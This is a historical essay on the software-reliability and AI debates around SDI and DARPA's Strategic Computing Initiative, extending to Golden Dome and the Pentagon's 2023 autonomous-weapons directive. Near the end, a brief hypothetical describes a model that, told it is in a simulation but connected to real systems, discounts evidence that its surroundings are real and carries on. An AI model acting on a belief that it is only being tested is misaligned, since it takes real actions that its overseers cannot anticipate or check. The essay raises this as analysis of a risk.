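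### A defence made of independent parts

The computer scientist Jim Horning spent a day in August 1985 with the panel that Parnas had left, later known as the Eastport Study Group, and described the visit in Neumann's digest. The members agreed with Parnas that no existing technique could produce the software in the Fletcher study, and that AI, automatic programming and proofs together would not make it possible. They hoped to change the design until the software became feasible. For example, each orbiting platform might act on its own and treat messages from the others as hints. One suggestion was to put the software in orbit five or ten years before the weapons and debug it by watching it run, though this would not test the most important parts. Horning would not have taken responsibility for the software himself, but he could not say flatly that nobody could deploy such software. He expected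 the designers to sacrifice reliability, because unreliability is hard to see before a system is in use.

CPSR's Boston chapter brought the two sides together at MIT for the debate that Jacky reported in the newsletter. The audience laughed when the moderator, Michael Dertouzos, mentioned that planners wanted a "consistent distributed database" of missile tracks, meaning one whose copies in many places always agree. *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002) reconstructs the main arguments from a recording. Parnas wanted the kind of confidence people have that their car will start, and said that nobody could have it in software with unknown specifications, no realistic tests and no time for repairs. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote *Computer Power and Human Reason*, agreed with Parnas about the specifications, according to Bowyer's *Video Review*.

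Charles Seitz, who had stayed on the panel, replied that the choice of architecture mattered much more than programming methods. He proposed a familiar hierarchy of modules that engineers could build and test piece by piece. Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, suggested that the software's size might even be an asset, and pointed to the space shuttle, which ran on large and complex software. Parnas answered that the president cannot telephone Moscow to delay a war the way NASA can delay a launch. In Bowyer's simplified version, Parnas said "We can't test it" and Seitz replied "We can build it". Bowyer thinks Parnas had the better argument, and on the question of trust that seems right.

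Richard Lipton, a Princeton professor on the panel and a former student of Parnas, had a more radical design. He presented it in a debate at Stanford on 19 December 1985. Dave Caulkins of CPSR described the debate in the Arms-Discussion Digest and warned that his own account might be biased. Lipton's design had no central battle management. Each platform would have its own sensors, weapons and computers, and different suppliers, possibly even the KGB, would write the software. Since the platforms would only advise one another, engineers could test each separately and add new ones at any time. Lipton compared this to American banking, which works reasonably well although nobody has tested it as a whole.

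Worden also expected the defence's elements to be independent. He said the government would consider deploying a defence only if it was stable in a crisis, able to survive attack and cheaper than the missiles needed to overwhelm it. His office put the defence's cost advantage at about ten to one. Richard Garwin, who had once defended launching under attack, described how the Soviets could counter the defence. They could fire old boosters as decoys, make real missiles imitate them, and put real warheads on a few decoys so that the defence could not ignore any. He preferred to negotiate both sides down to 1,000 warheads each.

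Parnas told Lipton that a collection of platforms is still a system, whatever its designers call it. Telling warheads from decoys would take all the available information, so the platforms would have to share what they saw. He also attacked the assumption that successive layers of defence would fail independently. If three layers each stop 90 percent of warheads and their failures are unrelated, only one warhead in a thousand gets through, but that could rise to nearly one in ten if the same decoy fools all three. Lipton's plan would have kept one programming error from disabling every platform, but different suppliers could still have made the same wrong guess about Soviet decoys.

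### Missing an attack or firing at nothing

Martin Moore, a software analyst who wrote to Neumann's digest, objected that people already relied on systems they could not fully test. He had written most of the central software for destroying stray rockets at Cape Canaveral. If it failed to destroy a rocket heading for a town, thousands might die, and if it fired by mistake, it could blow up a space shuttle, but he considered the risk acceptably low. His example shows that engineers can sometimes trust what they cannot fully test, although the crews at Cape Canaveral, unlike the operators of a missile defense, know which rocket is going up and when.

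SDI could have failed in the same two ways. If it missed an attack, the warheads would land. Parnas thought this possibility would do damage even in peacetime, since American leaders who could not trust the defence would keep their offensive missiles, while Soviet leaders would have to plan as though it worked. McCarthy noted that a defence need not be perfect to deter an attack, and someone on the panel suggested something similar to Horning. That is a reasonable case for a partial defence, but Parnas was judging the software by Reagan's stated goal of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". When Lin complained about deterrence becoming the primary goal, Cohen and Seitz answered in *Star Wars Software* that it was not the panel's job to propose national policy.

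False firing seems to have worried the panel less. Horning heard the argument that the lasers could not penetrate the atmosphere, so a malfunction could at worst destroy a harmless launch or satellite, unless the government also adopted a scheme for nuclear weapons that would pop up into space. In a crisis, however, Soviet leaders might take the loss of a warning satellite for the start of an attack. Requiring stronger evidence before firing would reduce that danger but make the system more likely to miss a real attack. Parnas himself said at Stanford that there was probably enough time for a person to make the overall decision to fire, so the machines would not necessarily have started a battle on their own.

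### From the 1988 assessment to Golden Dome

In 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment largely sided with the critics. Its report, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software*, found a significant probability that the defence would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in war. Like Parnas, the office based its judgement on experience with other large systems. In *Arguments that Count* (2013), the historian Rebecca Slayton explains that such judgements were slow to gain influence because computer scientists had few accepted laws or numbers to show that a program would fail, whereas physicists could calculate how powerful a laser had to be. McCarthy, who disagreed with the critics, had complained of the same gap.

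Nobody built the SDI system, so its software was never tested. *Strategic Defense Initiative* (2019) recounts that planners had turned to "Brilliant Pebbles", small interceptors in orbit, by the late 1980s, and that the Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 to concentrate on shorter-range missiles. Political support had collapsed with the end of the Cold War, so the cancellation does not prove the critics right. Later experience gives them some support. Bowyer quotes a count of 20 attempts over 15 years to hit a missile directly, of which six succeeded. None of the 20 involved a target that seriously tried to evade the defence. After an engineer alleged fraud in a contractor's software for identifying warheads, a review team found the programs "well designed", provided that the Pentagon was right about the enemy's warheads and decoys. Parnas had raised much the same reservation in 1985.

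Program verification has advanced a long way since then. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, an operating system core of nearly 9,000 lines. A computer checked every step, which largely answers Parnas's worry about long proofs that nobody reads. In 2025 and 2026 AI systems wrote difficult machine-checked proofs, reducing the labour that had kept such work rare. AI also writes and debugs large programs, much as Worden expected. These advances make it far more feasible to write a program that meets its specification, but they do not ensure that the specification is right. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety quoted by the blogger egdaylight, says that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". AI may well help designers think of cases they would have missed, but designers would still have no real attack to check the list against.

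President Trump revived the issue in January 2025 by ordering a national missile defence, now called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit. Its software must connect sensors and weapons from many suppliers and distinguish warheads from decoys that an enemy has not yet revealed. Engineers can test more of this than they could in 1985, by firing interceptors at real missiles and updating satellites already in orbit. They might also build in enough spare capacity to absorb some failures if only a handful of missiles were fired, a possibility Bowyer raised about the smaller defences planned in 2002. A large Russian attack would leave far less spare capacity, and the complete system would never have faced one before.

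## The case against artificial intelligence in weapons

Critics of SDI complained that a program can deal only with the situations its designers thought of. DARPA's planners knew the problem well and proposed to solve it with artificial intelligence. In its plan for the Strategic Computing Initiative, DARPA described a radar in a recent war that was supposed to follow aircraft through any manoeuvre. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent in groups of four aircraft that split in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all of them. The solution was logically simple, but nobody in the field could program it. Even with a crash effort, programmers at home took several days to write, test and fly out the correction.

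DARPA expected expert systems to shorten such delays. These programs act on rules taken from human experts, and people can read the rules and change them fairly quickly. But even a quick repair would have come after the first raid. DARPA therefore also wanted machines that could adapt by themselves to "unanticipated enemy behavior in the field", and most of the dispute was about whether anyone could build them.

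### Three machines

DARPA estimated that the first five years would cost $600 million. Military applications accounted for only $48 million of the $295 million budgeted up to 1986, and most of the rest was for chips, computers, AI software and research equipment. The planning charts ran to 1993 and set dates for increasingly difficult demonstrations, not for the delivery of finished weapons.

The army's autonomous land vehicle was to scout up to 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour. It would plan a route from a digital map, avoid obstacles, recognise landmarks, identify targets and report back. DARPA estimated that navigation alone would take 6,500 rules, applied at 7,000 a second. Existing expert systems averaged 2,000 rules and managed 50 to 100 a second. The vision system would need 10 to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what the most powerful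 conventional computers could do. All this equipment had to fit into 15 cubic feet.

The air force's pilot's associate would talk with the pilot in a noisy cockpit, watch for faults and advise on tactics. It would act by itself, for example to adjust the controls after damage to a wing, only where the pilot had arranged this beforehand. The navy's battle management system would show the commander of a carrier group what was happening, suggest what the enemy intended, simulate possible responses and explain their merits. Once the commander had chosen a response, the system would write and distribute the orders. It would also revise its own rules after each phase of the fighting.

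The pilot and the naval commander would have kept the important decisions. But elsewhere in the plan, DARPA imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out attacks. It acknowledged that commanders worried about how autonomous systems would behave as peace turned into war, when the rules for using force might change quickly. Its extreme example was missile defence, where "almost complete reliance" on automation seemed likely even though the decisions would be complex and unpredictable. DARPA presented this as a reason to build better computers rather than to limit what computers should decide.

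### Common sense

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman published their assessment in 1984. They objected to relying on automatic decisions in critical military situations, not to AI research or to military projects as such. *Communications of the ACM* carried a version in February 1985, which *Computers and People* reprinted that spring.

They agreed with DARPA that war was becoming faster and less predictable, but thought its reasoning was circular. DARPA argued that faster battles force commanders to rely on computers, but that existing computers cannot handle the uncertainty. Commanders must then rely on people, who cannot cope without computers, so the military needs better computers. Technology had itself created much of the speed. They suspected that in some circumstances neither people nor machines could decide reliably, and that promising otherwise would give policymakers and the public a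 false sense of security.

That part of the argument does not depend on how good AI becomes, because a cleverer decision-maker may not help if information is missing or time has run out. But it is an argument for avoiding such situations. It doesn't settle whether a person or a machine should decide once a country is in one, because a machine that decides badly might still do better than a person who has no time to decide.

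Ornstein and his colleagues objected to AI itself because it lacked common sense. Someone who gives a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres. The friend deals with these by drawing on a lifetime of experience, and nobody can tell beforehand which part of it will matter. They thought this undermined any attempt to write common sense down as rules. Expert systems had less common sense than a small child, so an unexpected event could make them do something bizarre. DARPA itself described war as full of unexpected events, so AI would be weakest where DARPA most wanted to use it. People with judgement had caught the false missile warnings, and Ornstein and his colleagues feared that DARPA wanted to replace such people.

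This was a fair criticism of expert systems in 1984. The authors also applied it to every possible computer, which was less convincing because they showed only that one way of giving machines common sense was likely to fail.

They sometimes made DARPA's plan sound more extreme than it was. They said DARPA clearly intended computers to control strategic weapons, but their evidence was the passage on missile defence, which was not one of the plan's three applications. They also quoted a long passage but left out DARPA's remark that leaders would continue to use computers for routine tasks. The plan did describe fully autonomous attack vehicles, however, and other CPSR members concentrated on those passages. These members asked who would program such a vehicle to recognise friendly troops, or women and children in its path.

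The paper also warned that AI researchers habitually promised too much. In the 1950s many had expected fully automatic translation soon, but it still did not exist. When a program fell short of "understanding", researchers tended to redefine the word. Politicians who took the claims literally could be badly misled, and the paper's example was Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA. At a Senate hearing on space-based lasers in April 1984, Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. Cooper replied, "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake." Biden told Cooper that he did not want him running the programme.

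### DARPA's defenders

Cooper made that remark about SDI, in an exchange that had already become heated, so it is weak evidence of what he wanted from SCI. In *Strategic Computing*, Alex Roland and Philip Shiman (2002) write that he was defending SDI out of loyalty and did not believe it would work. (DARPA commissioned their history of the programme and withdrew its money before they had finished.)

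Cooper had a better argument for SCI itself. He told Congress in 1983 that existing supercomputers were built for scientific calculation, which was of little use to the military, and that AI needed machines designed to process symbols. His argument addressed the shortage of computing power, but more power would not enable a machine to recognize which facts mattered in a situation nobody had foreseen. When the senators asked how a president could make an informed decision in the time available, he dismissed the question as hypothetical.

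In December 1984 a panel of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, endorsed DARPA's three applications and suggested others, including logistics. Two of its members had serious doubts. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists" on problems that were not ready to be solved. Robert Everett, who had helped develop the SAGE air defence system, thought the military needed a better understanding of its problems more than it needed faster computers. Neither man opposed military computing, so the technical doubts did not depend on CPSR's politics. According to Roland and Shiman, CPSR's opposition raised the programme's standing in the Pentagon, so it may even have helped DARPA.

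Mark Stefik's article *Strategic Computing at DARPA* (1985) came out in *Communications of the ACM* five months after the critics' piece. Stefik thought the initiative was ambitious, poorly defined in places and perhaps too tightly scheduled, but "basically sound". He was close to the critics on the schedule, since they had also complained of exaggerated promises. The rest of his verdict does not really contradict theirs, because SCI could be a sensible way to develop faster computers and better AI even if some of the intended uses were dangerous.

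### Who would choose the research?

CPSR's other objection concerned the universities. DARPA spent only about a tenth of its budget on computer science, but this made it the field's largest single funder in the United States, according to the abstract of *Strategic Computing at DARPA*. Beusmans and Wieckert (1989) point out in *Computing, research, and war* that the military had been the main supporter of AI research since around 1960 but did not tie the research to specific products until the 1980s.

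Winograd had already raised the subject in the newsletter. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman explained that under the new arrangement DARPA, rather than the researchers, would set the course of research. It would hold researchers to strict timetables and choose projects that could "pull" the technology towards military needs. In his chapter of *Computers in Battle* (1987), Jacky described DARPA as a "formerly benevolent sponsor of generic research" that had become "militant and politicized". He was almost as critical of the computer scientists who made excuses for it.

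DARPA had anticipated some of this. It planned to keep most of the basic research unclassified and to give the military applications to industry, partly to avoid draining the universities of computer scientists. SCI also brought new money, so it did not take funding from existing projects. One participant at a 1985 conference said, "Strategic Computing is already a success. We've got the money." The remark gives little sign that researchers were questioning the applications.

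The applications were partly a way to win funding from Congress. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to develop the underlying technology and see where it led. Cooper insisted on promising usable products because he did not think Congress would pay for anything so abstract. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, he also meant the applications to direct the research, so the critics were right about the intention. In practice the applications had less influence than the critics feared, and Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme ended up closer to Kahn's version than Cooper's.

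The researchers still depended on DARPA so heavily that one official's scientific opinion could put much of their field at risk. Jack Schwartz, who took over the agency's computing office in 1987, cut the money for AI because he thought the field was making too little progress, not because the military wanted something else. Leading AI researchers visited his successor, Barry Boehm, and convinced him that their field might not survive without DARPA, and Boehm restored the funds.

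### What a billion dollars bought

Roland and Shiman could not find an official account of what SCI had cost. Roland eventually obtained one through a freedom of information request. The total was almost exactly $1 billion, nearly all of it spent between 1984 and 1993.

DARPA ended the land vehicle programme far short of its goal. The main problem was vision, because no software could reliably turn millions of measurements into a coherent picture of the surroundings. Carnegie Mellon University continued to develop its own test vehicles, the NavLabs, which were much better than any autonomous vehicle of 1983, though none could do what DARPA had promised.

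The pilot's associate produced some useful parts but never became a complete assistant. Speech recognition, which it needed, improved quickly. By late 1989 a system called Sphinx could recognise a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, at close to normal speed. But in early 1990 the programme's speech systems still could not cope with noise and stress, which are hard to avoid in a fighter cockpit.

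Battle management did best. By the late 1980s the navy was using two expert systems, FRESH and CASES, extensively for planning and analysis at a fleet command centre. DART, a later addition to the programme, cut the time staff needed to plan the movement of troops and equipment from days or weeks to hours. In 1990 it helped the army move VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. Some people said that DART alone justified all of SCI's spending on AI.

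These systems helped people make plans, and the planners usually had time to check the results. The systems' success is consistent with the position of Ornstein and his colleagues, who had objected to automatic decisions in critical situations, not to every military use of AI. But few readers of their assessment would have expected rule-based programs to be so useful in a war.

The critics could cite some of the failures as confirmation of their views. DARPA had hoped for a general-purpose expert system that engineers could adapt to many tasks, but researchers never managed to combine different methods of reasoning, including reasoning under uncertainty, in one program. The land vehicle's trouble interpreting open country also resembles what the critics expected. Roland and Shiman instead attribute the failure of the programme as a whole to its parts never fitting together. The review *Computer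 technology* in Issues in Science and Technology points out that their book concentrates on individuals and doesn't treat the technologies in much depth. The book may therefore understate the technical difficulties.

Other setbacks were unrelated to CPSR's argument. Cooper, Kahn and Lynn Conway, who had written much of the plan, all left DARPA within months of one another in 1985. The programme went through at least eight management schemes. The budget cuts of 1986 and 1987 fell more heavily on SCI because President Reagan had exempted SDI. Schwartz then withdrew support from expert systems before anyone could show whether more time would have helped.

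The critics' most serious prediction was that an autonomous weapon would misjudge a situation nobody had foreseen. The prediction went untested because SCI produced no such weapon. By 1990, however, SCI included a lesser-known project that came closer to what they feared, the Survivable, Adaptive Planning Experiment. It was meant to cut the time needed to revise the American nuclear war plan from 18 months to three days, and the time needed to retarget strategic weapons from eight hours to three minutes, even during an attack. People would still have decided whether to launch, but the project would have made nuclear war faster, and the critics' argument had begun with concerns about speed.

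### After expert systems

Later developments in AI have weakened the argument about rules. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman may well have been right that nobody can write common sense down as rules, but present AI models learn from enormous quantities of text, images and other data instead, and they handle many situations that no programmer anticipated. Automatic translation is routine, and the models can easily suggest what to do about a fallen tree on the way to a friend's house.

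Their broader worry is more relevant today. A model that copes with many surprises could still go badly wrong if people misinformed it about where it was. Suppose that testers tell a model it is in a simulation, but a configuration error has connected it to real computers. The model might find evidence that its surroundings are real, discount it and carry on. The reverse happened in the 1979 alert, when NORAD's officers saw a simulated attack on live screens. An expert system would probably have no rule for noticing the mistake, while a present-day model could have the evidence and misjudge its importance.

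The U.S. Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, permits autonomous weapons and does not require a person to approve each attack. It does require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, and developers must test them under realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, as the pilots who defeated DARPA's radar did.
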